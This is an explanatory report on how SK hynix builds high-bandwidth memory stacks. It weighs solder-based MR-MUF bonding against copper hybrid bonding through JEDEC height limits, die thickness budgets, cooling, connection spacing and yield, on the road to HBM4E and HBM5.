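# SK hynix, hybrid bonding and the roadmap from HBM4E to HBM5

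## How an HBM stack is built and how its chips are joined

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of several stacked chips that work as a single part. The chips are DRAM, the same kind of memory that holds a laptop's open programs, but the stack sits right beside a processor and has a far wider connection to it than ordinary memory does. HBM4 is the current generation, and HBM4E and HBM5 come next.

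SK hynix, a South Korean memory company, took 50% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but the investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung passed it in the third (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, depend on HBM because they must fetch a language model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory each time the model produces a word or part of a word; without enough bandwidth, the processor spends more time waiting than computing (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025, *Scaling the Memory Wall*).

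SK hynix joins the chips in its stacks with solder. It is developing hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper, for stacks of 20 chips or more, but does not expect to have it ready before HBM5, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026).

### The parts of a stack

A die is a single chip cut from a silicon wafer. An HBM4 stack has 4, 8, 12 or 16 memory dies on top of one base die. The number in a name like "16-high" includes only the memory dies, so a 16-high stack contains 17 dies in total.

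Through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical copper conductors that pass through every memory die except the top one, carry data and power up and down the stack. SK hynix lists more than 20,000 of them for HBM4, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), an account of the company's talk at a chip conference in August. TSVs take up space that could hold memory. Patel and colleagues put SK hynix's HBM3 at 0.16 gigabits per square millimeter, compared with 0.296 for one of the company's ordinary DDR4 dies.

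The base die contains the logic that operates the stack, and all traffic between the memory dies and the processor passes through it, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*. Before HBM4, memory makers built base dies with the same manufacturing process as DRAM. HBM4 moved them to a logic process, the kind that processor makers use, which leaves room for extra circuitry such as the memory controller, according to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026). 권 (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스 'ICE·TSMC 협력' vs 삼성 '원스톱·빛'…패키징 격돌* that SK hynix works on the base die with TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer.

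The stack and the processor sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine wiring, and the whole assembly forms one package. Even the previous generation, HBM3E, needs more than a thousand wires between each stack and the processor, and Patel and colleagues note that neither a circuit board nor an ordinary package substrate can carry wires that densely. The stacks also have to touch or nearly touch the processor's edge, and only two of its four edges are free for memory, so fitting more memory next to the processor means making the stacks taller. JEDEC, the industry body that writes the HBM standard, limits the height of the finished HBM4 stack to 775 micrometers (µm), about the thickness of a bank card.

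### Bandwidth and capacity

Two short formulas cover most of what a product announcement says about an HBM stack. The first gives bandwidth, the amount of data that the stack can move each second:

bandwidth (GB/s) = number of data connections × pin speed (Gb/s) ÷ 8

Pin speed is the data rate of one connection, in gigabits per second. Dividing by 8 turns bits into bytes. JEDEC's announcement of HBM4, which Business Wire carried, specifies 2,048 connections at up to 8 Gb/s:

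2,048 × 8 ÷ 8 = 2,048 GB/s, or about 2 TB/s

For comparison, Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* gives the example of a common DDR5 memory module on a circuit board, which has 64 connections running at 6.4 Gb/s each, for a total of 51.2 GB/s. One HBM4 stack is 40 times as fast, mainly because it has 32 times as many connections, each only a quarter faster.

The bandwidth gain from HBM3E to HBM4 also came mainly from doubling the number of connections, from 1,024 to 2,048. ServeTheHome gives 1,024 GB/s for HBM3E, which matches the formula at 8 Gb/s per connection. Makers can also run the connections faster than the standard requires. SK hynix advertises over 10 Gb/s per connection for its HBM4, which would put a stack above 2.5 TB/s.

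The second formula gives capacity:

capacity (GB) = number of memory dies × capacity per die (GB)

The HBM4 standard allows dies of 24 or 32 gigabits, which is 3 or 4 gigabytes, according to Flaherty, in *HBM4 standard doubles channel count for AI boost*. A 16-high stack of the smaller dies holds

16 × 3 GB = 48 GB

and a 12-high stack holds 36 GB. With the larger dies a 16-high stack would reach 64 GB, the most that the standard permits.

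Adding memory dies to a stack raises its capacity but does not by itself raise its bandwidth, because the new dies share the existing channels. *RoMe* (Nam, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes how HBM4 treats every four memory dies as a group. The stack's 2,048 connections form 32 independent channels, and each channel can reach any group, but only one at a time. Going from 12 dies to 16 adds a fourth group on the same channels, so a full stack takes longer to read. At 2,048 GB/s, reading a full 36 GB stack takes about 18 milliseconds, and a 48 GB stack about 23.

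### Joining dies with solder: MR-MUF

SK hynix has used mass reflow molded underfill (MR-MUF) in its HBM since 2019. Mass reflow means melting all the solder joints at once. Molded underfill is the liquid compound that then fills the gaps between the dies and hardens. *A Study on the Advanced Chip to Wafer Stack* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023), a paper by SK hynix engineers, describes the process for an 8-high stack.

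The first step is to thin whole wafers. A finished DRAM wafer is about 775 µm thick, and its TSVs are holes that the factory has etched partway through the silicon, lined and plated full of copper. Workers fix the wafer face down on a support and grind away the back until the copper shows. Each die is then 30 to 50 µm thick, Semiconductor Engineering reports, or roughly half the width of a human hair. The top die stays thicker so that it can survive later handling.

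The next step is bumping, in which the factory plates copper pillars onto the wafer and caps each one with tin-silver solder to form microbumps. The microbumps in SK hynix's current HBM are about 30 µm apart, center to center, according to Silicon Almanac. Most of the memory wafers need bumps on both faces because their dies sit between two others.

Before stacking, a saw cuts the memory wafer into dies. The base dies stay together as an uncut wafer, and the memory dies are stacked on top of them. A machine picks up each memory die, dips its bumps in flux (which cleans the metal so that solder will stick to it) and places it on the die below. Placement has to be accurate to a few micrometers or better.

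Dies this thin curl, and if one curls too much, some of its bumps do not reach their pads and the solder there does not form a joint. Lee and colleagues found that every joint formed reliably as long as the dies curled by no more than 20 µm in either direction. They had been completing one stack before starting the next, which put dies from neighboring spots on the wafer into the same stack, and neighboring dies tend to curl the same way. When they instead placed one layer across all the stacks before starting the next layer, each stack got a mix of dies whose curls partly balanced out, and the tolerance widened to 30 µm.

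Reflow heats the wafer and all its stacks once, with no press holding the dies down. The solder melts at around 220 °C, and the joints in every layer form together as it cools.

A single operation fills the gaps between dies and encloses the stacks in epoxy. The liquid epoxy flows under pressure into the gaps, which were 15 µm high in the 8-high stacks, and its filler particles are no more than 3 µm across so that they fit. The main problem is air, which collects near the center of a die and leaves a void when the epoxy hardens. Lee and colleagues still found voids after lowering the air pressure in the mold, pressing harder, and laying the epoxy down in a spiral and several zigzag patterns. They reduced the void rate to zero with a pattern that ran a line of epoxy through the center of every die. After molding, the manufacturer can test each finished stack before it goes into an expensive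 package with a processor.

Samsung and Micron use a different solder method, thermocompression with non-conductive film (TC-NCF). A solid film goes between each pair of dies, and a heated press squeezes the dies together until the film flows around the bumps and the solder joins. The press must repeat this for every layer, whereas MR-MUF forms all the joints in one reflow and fills all the gaps in one molding step.

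### Joining dies copper to copper: hybrid bonding

Hybrid bonding joins two flat faces directly, without solder or the gap that solder creates. Copper pads bond to copper pads, and the insulator around them bonds to the insulator opposite, which is why the method is called "hybrid." *Assessment of the Risk of Crack Formation at a Hybrid Bonding Interface* (Le and Choa, 2024) describes the usual sequence of steps.

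The factory first coats the wafer with an insulator, typically silicon oxide with a thin layer of silicon carbonitride on top. It etches small cavities in the coating, lines them with a barrier that keeps copper from leaking out, and plates them full of copper. The filled cavities are the pads, which are 3 to 5 µm wide and 2 µm thick in Le and Choa's models.

Next, chemical mechanical polishing (CMP) grinds the surface with an abrasive, reactive liquid until it is almost perfectly flat. This removes the surplus copper and leaves each pad a few nanometers (millionths of a millimeter) lower than the insulator around it. Engineers call this recess dishing, and they want some of it because copper that stuck out above the insulator would keep the insulator surfaces apart.

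A plasma then activates the insulator by breaking chemical bonds at its surface. The broken bonds pick up –OH groups from the air, which makes the surface ready to stick. A machine aligns the two faces so that each copper pad sits over its counterpart, then brings them together at room temperature. The insulator surfaces stick together at once, weakly at first, but the copper pads do not yet touch.

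Alignment is never perfect, and the error is significant for pads this small. In one of Le and Choa's models, two 4 µm pads are offset by 1 µm, so a strip of copper on each pad faces insulator. Another model pairs a 3 µm pad with a 5 µm one, which allows 1 µm of misalignment in any direction.

Heating finishes the joint. Copper expands more than the insulator does, so the pads swell toward each other, meet, and press together until copper atoms move across the boundary and the two pads become one piece of metal. The force comes entirely from inside, with no press. *Low-Temperature Cu/SiO2 Hybrid Bonding with Low Contact Resistance Using (111)-Oriented Cu Surfaces* gives the expansion rates as 16.6 millionths per degree Celsius for copper and 4.4 millionths for silicon oxide. From these one can make a rough estimate of how far a 2 µm (2,000 nm) pad rises against its surroundings between 25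 °C and 300 °C:

(16.6 − 4.4) × 10⁻⁶ × 275 × 2,000 nm ≈ 6.7 nm

At 200 °C, the figure is only about 4.3 nm. If polishing left the pad 5 nm deep, the hotter treatment would close the gap, but 200 °C would fall just short. This estimate ignores how copper softens and how the insulator squeezes it from the sides, but Le and Choa's computer simulation, which includes the softening, gives a similar picture. At the better-bonded edge of the pad in their model, once dishing passed 5 nm, more than 10% of the area stayed unbonded at 200 °C, compared with under 5% at 300 °C. Too much heat can also cause damage, because pads that keep expanding after they meet push the insulator surfaces apart. Le and Choa found a significant risk of cracks at 350 °C.

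### Whole wafers or single dies

Manufacturers can hybrid-bond whole wafers or single dies, and reports about "hybrid bonding" do not always specify which. In wafer-to-wafer bonding, manufacturers bond two complete wafers face to face and then cut them into dies, so each die is joined to whichever die lay opposite, whether or not both work. *Constitutive Model of Secondary Annealing Behavior of Cu-Cu Joints* describes an experiment that used this method. The researchers joined two 12-inch wafers at room temperature, heated the pair to 300 °C, and then cut it into chips 3 mm square.

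In die-to-wafer bonding, the manufacturer first cuts up one of the wafers, then picks out the dies that passed their tests and places them one at a time. Companies propose this version for HBM. The process SK hynix showed at Hot Chips places the dies individually at room temperature and then heats them above 200 °C. Applied Materials, a chip-equipment maker, already sells a combined die-to-wafer bonding system, which An and Zhao (2026) describe in *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*.

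A stack can use more than one joining method. Hamed Gholami Derami of the materials supplier Brewer Science told Semiconductor Engineering that companies are exploring stacks that use hybrid bonding to join memory dies face to face in pairs, and microbumps to join each pair to the next.

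## The case for keeping solder joints: thickness rules and the reach of MR-MUF

The main reason to keep solder through HBM4E, and perhaps longer, is that MR-MUF already works in mass production and hybrid bonding for HBM does not yet. The other reason is that shorter stacks, one of the main attractions of hybrid bonding, matter less each time JEDEC raises the height limit.

SK hynix has added layers to MR-MUF stacks before. In September 2024 it began mass-producing a 12-high HBM3E stack, which it kept no taller than the 8-high one by making the dies 40% thinner, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix shows off HBM3E 12-Hi chips*. In July 2024 the company had told investors that it was considering both MR-MUF and hybrid bonding for 16-high HBM4, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "Developing Technology in Preparation for 6th Generation HBM4 Demand"*. It stayed with MR-MUF. By August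 2026 the 12-high HBM4 was in mass production and customers were testing the 16-high version, Tom's Hardware reports. The HBM4E samples that SK hynix shipped in June 2026 are also 12-high, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix ships samples of 12-layer next-gen HBM4E* (2026).

The expected switch to hybrid bonding keeps moving later. The industry once expected it in HBM4. In July, TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Reconsider Hybrid Bonding Timeline* (2026) gave 16-high HBM4E as the earliest likely starting point, and SK hynix now points to HBM5. According to *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* (Chiang, 2026), even HBM5 may be too early because the process is costly and hard to control.

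### How the height limit has moved

The thickness limit was 720 µm through HBM3E. While JEDEC was drafting HBM4, two rounds of talks failed because some companies opposed raising the limit to 775 µm, and a third reached agreement after the memory makers argued that 720 µm had "reached its limit," according to TweakTown's *JEDEC chills on next-gen HBM4 thickness*, which relays a report by ZDNet Korea.

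Sources date this decision to 2024, 2025 or 2026, partly because an agreement came well before the published standard. The agreement that ZDNet Korea reported dates from 2024, but it was not yet a rule. JEDEC's outline of HBM4 in July 2024 gave no height, and Asia Business Daily's *JEDEC "Next-Generation Standard Nearing Completion"* attributed the standard's delay to disagreement over height. JEDEC published the standard in April 2025. Silicon Almanac points out that JEDEC's press release gives no height either, so the public figure comes from news reports. TrendForce's *JEDEC Finalizes HBM4 Standard, Potentially Easing Pressure on Hybrid Bonding Adoption* (2025) cites ZDNet for a nominal 775 µm for both 12-high and 16-high stacks.

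*The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026) dates the decision to "earlier this year." That is hard to reconcile with a standard published in 2025, and may reflect confusion with this year's talks about increasing the height further.

The thickness limits reported from those talks have risen. In March, TrendForce's *Industry Weigh 825–900 μm HBM Thickness for 20-High Stacks* (2026) reported a range of 825 to 900 µm for future generations such as HBM4E and HBM5, and DIGITIMES put the top of the range above 900 µm. In April, TrendForce's *JEDEC Reportedly Plans to Relax HBM Height Specs to ~900µm* (2026) reported a limit of about 900 µm, starting with HBM4E. By July, the reported range was 900 to 1,000 µm for generations that include 20-high HBM5. TrendForce was summarizing the Korean press each time, and much of that reporting relied on unnamed sources.

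JEDEC does not appear to have decided anything since. In early September, *TSMC, HBM 패키징 당분간 '마이크로범프'…협력사에 5μm 숙제* (이, 2026) still gave 775 µm as the limit. JEDEC published a related standard this year, SPHBM4, but it keeps HBM4's memory dies and changes how the stack connects to the processor.

To keep to its usual schedule, JEDEC would have to choose a new thickness limit for HBM4E by the end of 2026 at the latest. TrendForce notes that JEDEC usually settles key specifications 12 to 18 months before commercial production, and Semiconductor Engineering expects HBM4E production in 2027. JEDEC has much longer for HBM5, which Semiconductor Engineering expects around the end of the decade.

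### Why the limit is 775 µm

Jaesik Lee, vice president of package engineering at SK hynix America, explained the number at Hot Chips in August. Processors are cut from wafers 775 µm thick. The processor and the memory stacks share one cold plate, which carries away their heat. The manufacturer grinds both the processor and the stacks down to bare silicon before attaching the plate. A stack that started out taller than the processor would stick up beside it.

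A taller stack therefore requires changes elsewhere in the package. If a 900 µm stack is next to a 775 µm processor, the plate sits 125 µm above the processor, which runs hotter than the stack. The package designer would have to fill that gap with a material that conducts heat well, cut a step into the plate, or use a thicker processor.

Processors may get thicker anyway. TSMC's SoIC method stacks logic dies on top of each other, which TrendForce reports would add several tens of micrometers to the processor's height. Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, and Amazon's cloud business reportedly plan to use it. SoIC is itself a form of hybrid bonding, so copper joints in the processor could give memory makers room to keep solder. But SoIC would bring a processor to only about 825 µm, so the proposals for 900 or 1,000 µm would need some further change to the package. A processor without SoIC would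 still be 775 µm thick.

### A height budget

Whether solder fits under a given limit is a matter of simple arithmetic:

number of memory dies × (die thickness + gap) + base die thickness ≤ height limit

Suppose that the base die is 60 µm thick, a figure chosen only for illustration. A 16-high stack under the present limit then has

(775 − 60) ÷ 16 ≈ 45 µm

for each layer, meaning one die and one gap. The same calculation for other stacks and limits gives:

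| Stack | Height limit (µm) | Room per layer (µm) |
|---|---|---|
| 12-high | 720 | 55 |
| 16-high | 720 | 41 |
| 12-high | 775 | 60 |
| 16-high | 775 | 45 |
| 20-high | 775 | 36 |
| 20-high | 825 | 38 |
| 20-high | 900 | 42 |
| 20-high | 1,000 | 47 |

A 900 µm limit would give a 20-high stack about the same room per layer as a 16-high stack would have had under the old 720 µm limit, which the memory makers fought to change. At 1,000 µm, a 20-high stack would have slightly more room per layer than SK hynix's 16-high stack has now. So the case for solder at 20-high depends a good deal on which of the rumored limits JEDEC picks.

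Tom's Hardware reports from Lee's talk that the dies in 16-high HBM4 are "around 50 microns" thick. That cannot be true of all sixteen, because sixteen 50 µm dies would total 800 µm, which is over the thickness limit even without the base die or the gaps between dies.

Lee's slides allow a better estimate. According to 凤凰网's *SK海力士披露下一代HBM内存先进封装技术，引入英特尔EMIB* (2026), the move to 16-high cut die thickness to 0.9 times its previous value, the gap to 0.5 times and the bump spacing to 0.9 times. (ServeTheHome, which was reporting live, has all three cut roughly in half. Sixteen layers would then need only about 440 µm, and nobody would be worried about height.) If the comparison is with 12-high HBM3E, which had 55 µm per layer, there are two equations for two unknowns:

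die + gap = 55

0.9 × die + 0.5 × gap = 44.7

They give a 43 µm die and a 12 µm gap for the 12-high stack, and so about 39 µm and 6 µm for the 16-high. If Lee was comparing with 12-high HBM4, which has 60 µm per layer, the 16-high figures would be about 34 µm and 11 µm. The article puts the height of HBM4's bumps at about 10 µm, which is closer to the 11 µm gap, although it is mainly about the bumps underneath the stack. In both cases, the average die in the 16-high stack is between about 34 and 39 µm thick. Most dies are probably a little thinner than that average, since the top die is thicker than the rest.

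If SK hynix kept those gaps in a 20-high stack at 775 µm, it would have to grind the dies to between 25 and 30 µm. With hybrid bonding, the same stack could have dies of nearly 36 µm, about as thick as today's. This height argument for hybrid bonding holds only while the limit stays near 775 µm, because at 1,000 µm a soldered 20-high stack could have dies of 36 to 41 µm.

### Thin dies and narrow gaps

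A stack that fits under the limit can still be hard to make. Lee described the main manufacturing challenge of 16-high stacks as filling gaps half their former size while keeping very thin dies from warping.

Trapped air was already hard to remove from the 15 µm gaps in SK hynix's 8-high stacks. A gap of 6 to 11 µm is only two to four times the width of the largest particles in the epoxy.

Warping is harder to manage with MR-MUF, which has no press, than with the rival TC-NCF process. 凤凰网 reports that Lee's slides described MR-MUF as more productive and better at letting heat out, but more prone to warped dies and gap-filling defects. ServeTheHome reports roughly the reverse. The 凤凰网 version fits both Lee's remarks and the way the two processes work, so ServeTheHome probably mixed up the columns. Shorter bumps presumably make warping harder to tolerate, since they leave less solder to reach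 a pad that has curled away.

Suppliers are also uneasy about short bumps. 이 reports that Japanese materials companies say they have trouble guaranteeing quality below 15 µm, and that TSMC has nevertheless asked its suppliers to develop joints of about 5 µm and matching underfill. These joints are for attaching finished stacks to the interposer, not for joining dies inside the stack, and volume production is probably two years away. Still, TSMC's request suggests that it expects solder joints to keep shrinking. 이 expects TSMC to keep using solder for this joint until late HBM4 or early HBM5.

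The evidence that MR-MUF works in volume production is solid for 12-high stacks but only partial for 16-high stacks, which are still in customer testing. SK hynix's Kim Ji-hoon said at an industry conference in San Jose in September that stacking beyond 12 dies creates bottlenecks in heat, yield and packaging, according to 헤럴드경제's *HBM 수율·수명 충족해야 하이브리드 본딩 도입* (2026).

### Cost and the spacing of connections

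Hybrid bonding requires new equipment, and Semiconductor Engineering expects the first HBM generation that uses it to cost more per package. The cost per bit might not rise if the new stacks also hold more data. But a company that switched early to hybrid bonding would compete with companies still using solder, whose prices would set the market price.

Solder can still fit enough connections between dies for HBM4, according to Semiconductor Engineering. It reports that solder techniques work down to a spacing of about 10 µm, the same spacing it gives for HBM4, so copper would add cost without adding anything HBM4 needs. Buyers might accept a higher price if solder could no longer fit enough connections.

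The 10 µm figure does not match other reports about SK hynix. According to ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips slides, MR-MUF cannot place microbumps less than 18 µm apart, a higher limit than Semiconductor Engineering's argument assumes. SK hynix's microbumps are currently about 30 µm apart, so the company is still far from that limit.

SK hynix plans to double the number of TSVs in future products, but that alone does not seem to force a change from solder to copper. If each of HBM4's roughly 20,000 TSVs takes up a square 30 µm on a side, together they cover about 18 mm², or an eighth of a stack that measures 12.8 by 11 mm. At a spacing of 18 µm, 40,000 TSVs would cover only 13 mm², though real layouts are more complicated than this rough estimate. TrendForce relays a prediction that the need for hybrid bonding will return when the number of connections rises dramatically, and a second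 doubling might well be enough to bring it back.

### Whether customers want taller stacks

Much of the pressure to replace solder comes from the expectation of taller stacks, but buyers seem in less of a hurry for them than the roadmaps suggest. A memory executive quoted in TrendForce's July report said talks with customers about 16-high HBM remain limited and that 12-high should stay the mainstream product in HBM4E.

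Nvidia may use stacks with fewer layers than planned in Rubin Ultra, an accelerator due in the second half of 2027. It had planned to use 12-high HBM4E. It is now considering 8-high or 12-high HBM4, or 8-high HBM4E, according to a TrendForce report that 헤럴드경제 relayed in September. An 8-high stack has about 89 µm per layer under the present height limit, twice as much as a 16-high stack, so it can be built without hybrid bonding or a new height rule.

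This would weaken demand for tall stacks, but the report describes options, not a decision. If Nvidia is holding back because it cannot get enough of the better memory, it still wants tall stacks, and orders could return once supply improves. If it has found that it can do without the extra capacity, SK hynix has less reason to hurry.

Manufacturers can also add capacity without adding layers. A 12-high stack of 4 GB dies would hold 48 GB, the same as SK hynix's 16-high stack of 3 GB dies. TrendForce reports that manufacturers are making dies wider instead of adopting hybrid bonding, which has raised demand for a solder-bonding machine that the Korean company Hanmi Semiconductor built for larger dies.

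SK hynix still expects to replace solder eventually. Lee Kang-wook, a vice president of package development there, has said that hybrid bonding will be essential at 20 layers or more, according to TrendForce's April report. Judged on height alone, his claim is convincing under a 775 µm limit and still plausible under a 900 µm one. If JEDEC raised the limit to 1,000 µm, the case for hybrid bonding at 20 layers would depend mostly on heat and the number of connections.

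## The case for hybrid bonding, and how far SK hynix has got with it

SK hynix's engineers want hybrid bonding for stacks of 20 dies or more. They say it would allow thicker dies in the same height, put connections closer together, save power and make the stack easier to cool. Of these benefits, closer connections are the hardest to get without hybrid bonding. A higher JEDEC height limit would allow thicker dies with solder too, and SK hynix plans a separate cooling design, iHBM, for HBM5. The company has made a working 12-high hybrid-bonded stack, but in April 2026 it was still trying to raise the yield enough for mass production.

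### Thicker dies and closer connections

Hybrid bonding leaves almost no gap between dies, so nearly all of a stack's height can be silicon. According to 凤凰网, SK hynix said in its Hot Chips slides in August that hybrid bonding allows memory dies 24% thicker than MR-MUF does. The height budget supports this figure. A 16-high stack has about 45 µm per layer, and dividing that by 1.24 gives an MR-MUF die of about 36 µm, which is within the 34 to 39 µm estimated for SK hynix's current product.

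Thicker dies curl less because a plate's stiffness rises with the cube of its thickness. A die that is 24% thicker is nearly twice as stiff (1.24³ ≈ 1.9). But a 20-high soldered stack could have equally thick dies if JEDEC raised the height limit by about 140 µm, to roughly 915 µm, which is within the range it is reportedly considering.

Connection spacing is a better argument for copper. SK hynix says MR-MUF cannot go below 18 µm. Hybrid bonding can go far below that. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC already bonds logic chips at 6 µm and plans to reach 4.5 µm by 2029. At 6 µm, nine times as many connections fit in the same area as at 18 µm.

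HBM might not be able to use all of these connections, because the signals also have to pass through each die, and TSVs take up more room than copper pads. TSMC's figures for its logic chips are about 14,000 signals per square millimeter between two dies bonded face to face, but only about 1,500 where the signals pass through TSVs. Connections 18 µm apart would already provide about 3,100 per square millimeter. Memory makers design their TSVs differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that SK hynix would also have to shrink its TSVs before copper joints could increase bandwidth.

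Fewer figures are available for power savings. Microbumps make a stack use more power to move data, according to 헤럴드경제, and direct copper joints shorten the path. Samsung's figure for a related design, zHBM, is about 70% less DRAM power than HBM5, 권 (2026) reports in *HBM을 더 똑똑하게” 삼성 vs “더 높게” SK…핫칩스서 격돌*. zHBM would stack the memory directly on top of the processor. Much of the saving presumably comes from removing the trip across the interposer, so we can infer little from it about copper joints inside an ordinary stack. SK hynix has also saved power without such joints, as its soldered HBM4 is more than 40% more power-efficient than HBM3E.

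Equipment makers argue for hybrid bonding more strongly than SK hynix does. Counterpoint Research's *Hybrid Bonding Expands from Logic to Memory* (2026) describes microbumps as a bottleneck for signals, power and heat, and calls the change to copper inevitable in the long term. The article credits Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, as a source for its comparison of the two methods. Besi and its partner Applied Materials, which owns a stake in Besi, both profit if memory makers switch. Tom's Hardware reported that analysts expected Besi's hybrid bonding revenue to rise from about €36 million in 2023 to about €476 million by 2026. The equipment makers' technical points are mostly the same as SK hynix's, but their view of the timing deserves some suspicion.

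### Heat

Faster stacks produce more heat, and taller stacks are harder to cool. The speed of each connection has risen from 1 Gb/s in early HBM to 8 Gb/s in HBM4, which concentrates more power in about the same area. Thinner dies also make cooling harder, because oxide, which conducts heat poorly, then makes up a larger share of the stack.

SK hynix says the "thermal burden" rises 2.2 times, but reports differ on the period. Tom's Hardware describes this as the increase across all the HBM generations on the slide, while 凤凰网 describes it as the increase every two generations, over which bandwidth nearly doubles. The difference matters because heat that more than doubled every two generations would soon cancel out any single improvement in cooling.

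The usual measure of how well a package cools is thermal resistance, the number of degrees by which it heats up for each watt of power:

temperature rise = power × thermal resistance

Hybrid bonding lowers the resistance because it removes the underfill between dies, which conducts heat poorly. SK hynix claims a reduction of 35%, even with more layers. If "thermal burden" means heat output, then 2.2 times the heat at 0.65 times the resistance gives

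2.2 × 0.65 ≈ 1.4

so the stack would still heat up about 40% more than before. Copper joints would help, but they would not be enough.

Samsung claimed a smaller gain in March, saying that hybrid bonding cuts thermal resistance by more than 20% compared with thermocompression bonding. Samsung's solder method traps more heat than MR-MUF does, so its reported gain should be the larger of the two. The two companies probably measured different stacks or started from different baselines, and the benefit for a 20-high product is uncertain.

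### iHBM: cooling the hot spot directly

SK hynix announced iHBM in May 2026 as another way to remove heat from HBM packages. The hottest part of a package is the die-to-die physical layer (D2D PHY), the circuitry that passes data between the base die and the processor. In existing products, heat from the D2D PHY leaves through the memory dies above it, according to the company's announcement, *SK hynix Inc. Unveils iHBM Cooling Technology for Next-Generation AI Memory Systems* (Semicon Leaders Asia, 2026).

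iHBM adds blocks of a silicon-based material that conducts heat but not electricity. They sit in the D2D PHY area and carry its heat up to the cold plate by a separate path, as 권 (2026) explains in *삼성전자 '생각하는 메모리' vs SK하이닉스 '식히는 HBM'*. SK hynix claims that this lowers thermal resistance by 30%, though the announcement gives no test conditions.

That alone is nearly as large as the 35% claimed for hybrid bonding, and SK hynix makes iHBM with its existing MR-MUF process, so it can get much of the cooling benefit while keeping solder. The two are not exact substitutes, because the blocks draw heat from one hot spot, while heat from the memory dies still has to pass through the joints above them. That path is longer in a 20-high stack.

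SK hynix could also use both. 凤凰网 describes the iHBM reduction as additional to the one from hybrid bonding. If the two simply multiplied, the sum would come out almost even:

2.2 × 0.65 × 0.70 ≈ 1.0

The stack would run about as hot as before, despite 2.2 times the heat. In practice it would probably run hotter, because the two percentages describe different paths for the heat.

iHBM cannot rescue the products now on the way. Jaesik Lee said at Hot Chips that the blocks cannot go into any HBM generation already in design. The likely reason is space, because engineers have to leave room for the blocks when they lay out the dies. The May announcement does promise customers "minimal design adjustments," but that refers to the package around the stack.

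HBM5 is the first named target for iHBM. 권 (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스, 발열 잡는 'iHBM' 공급망 협의 착수…HBM 선두 수성 승부수* that SK hynix began talks in October with materials, parts and equipment suppliers about using iHBM in products and mass-producing it. Samsung has a similar structure, the Heat Path Block. 이 (2026) reports in *삼성·SK, '핫칩스 2026'서 차세대 HBM 병목 다른 해법 제시* that Samsung says it lowers peak temperature by more than 35%. That figure is not comparable with SK hynix's 30%, which measures resistance rather than temperature. Both companies are testing their designs for HBM5, and TrendForce lists these designs among the reasons hybrid bonding has become less urgent.

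### Why it is hard to make

Logic manufacturers already use hybrid bonding in volume. AMD has sold processors with a hybrid-bonded cache for years, and Intel began shipping a hybrid-bonded server processor in the first half of 2026. These products typically bond one layer of dies onto another. A 20-high HBM stack needs 20 such layers on top of its base die, and a failure at any of them can ruin the whole stack.

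Each layer needs two extremely flat faces, so a 20-layer stack has 40 faces to polish, and most of the dies must be polished on both sides. Tom's Hardware reports that the insulator can vary in height by no more than about 0.2 nanometers, roughly the width of an atom. Solder tolerates much more unevenness because it fills uneven spots as it melts.

Chiang singles out two obstacles, the 300 °C heat treatment and uneven copper after polishing. They are connected because the deeper the copper pads sit after polishing, the more heat they need to meet. By the earlier rough estimate, 300 °C is enough for a depth of 5 nanometers and 200 °C is not. DRAM cells tolerate heat less well than logic circuits do, so SK hynix has good reason to bond at a lower temperature. But that works only if polishing leaves every pad in a shallower and more even recess.

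Particles are a separate problem, because a speck smaller than a micrometer holds the two surfaces apart and opens a gap across many pads at once. In MR-MUF the dies sit several micrometers apart, so a speck that size would often do no harm. Sawing the memory wafers before bonding adds to the risk because it makes dust.

Alignment looks more manageable, at least at the spacing HBM needs. The French research institute CEA-Leti showed this year that it could bond single dies with connections 1 µm apart, far finer than HBM's 18 µm. Speed is harder. Applied Materials and Besi cite about 1,600 die placements per hour for Kinex, their joint bonding system. At 20 placements per stack, that makes

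1,600 ÷ 20 = 80 stacks per hour

or about 700,000 a year if the machine never stopped. SK hynix reportedly paid about $15 million for a system from the same two companies. If it runs at that speed, even charging its whole price to one year's output would add only about $21 to each stack. This leaves out the clean room, the staff and the other equipment, but it suggests that the price of the bonder matters less than how many of the stacks work.

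### Yield over 20 joints

If every joint between dies has to work, and joints fail independently, then

stack yield = (yield per joint)^(number of joints)

A "joint" here means the entire bonded surface between two dies, with its thousands of connections. A 20-high stack has 20 joints, counting the one on the base die.

| Yield per joint | 12-high stack | 16-high stack | 20-high stack |
|---|---|---|---|
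| 99% | 89% | 85% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 94% | 92% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

At a 99% yield per joint, SK hynix would throw away almost one stack in five, along with all the good dies in it. It would use 24 or 25 memory dies for each working stack, compared with just over 20 at 99.9%. The same formula applies to soldered stacks, but SK hynix has been able to improve its MR-MUF joints since 2019.

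The formula is a simplification. Memory makers build in spare connections, so they can repair some bad joints. Defects also tend to cluster, as when one badly polished wafer spoils many dies, so fewer stacks fail for the same number of bad joints. But the formula also leaves out some losses, because it ignores dies that crack in handling and stacks that fail later.

In September 2026, Kim Ji-hoon, a senior director at SK hynix America, said the company would not compromise on two standards for adopting hybrid bonding, a yield of 90 to 98% and a lifetime of three to five years, according to 헤럴드경제. The article does not specify which yield Kim meant. If it was the yield of finished stacks, each joint in a 20-high product would need a yield between 99.5% and 99.9%. If it was the yield of each joint, 90% would leave 12% of 20-high stacks working, and 98% would leave 67%. No company would start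 mass production at those stack yields, so Kim almost certainly meant something closer to the yield of finished stacks.

Yield also falls as layers are added. A process that barely reached 90% yield on 12-high stacks, or about 99.1% per joint, would yield only 84% on 20-high ones. Even after succeeding at 12-high, SK hynix would therefore have more work to do before it could use hybrid bonding in the taller stacks where it says it needs it.

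### SK hynix's trials and orders

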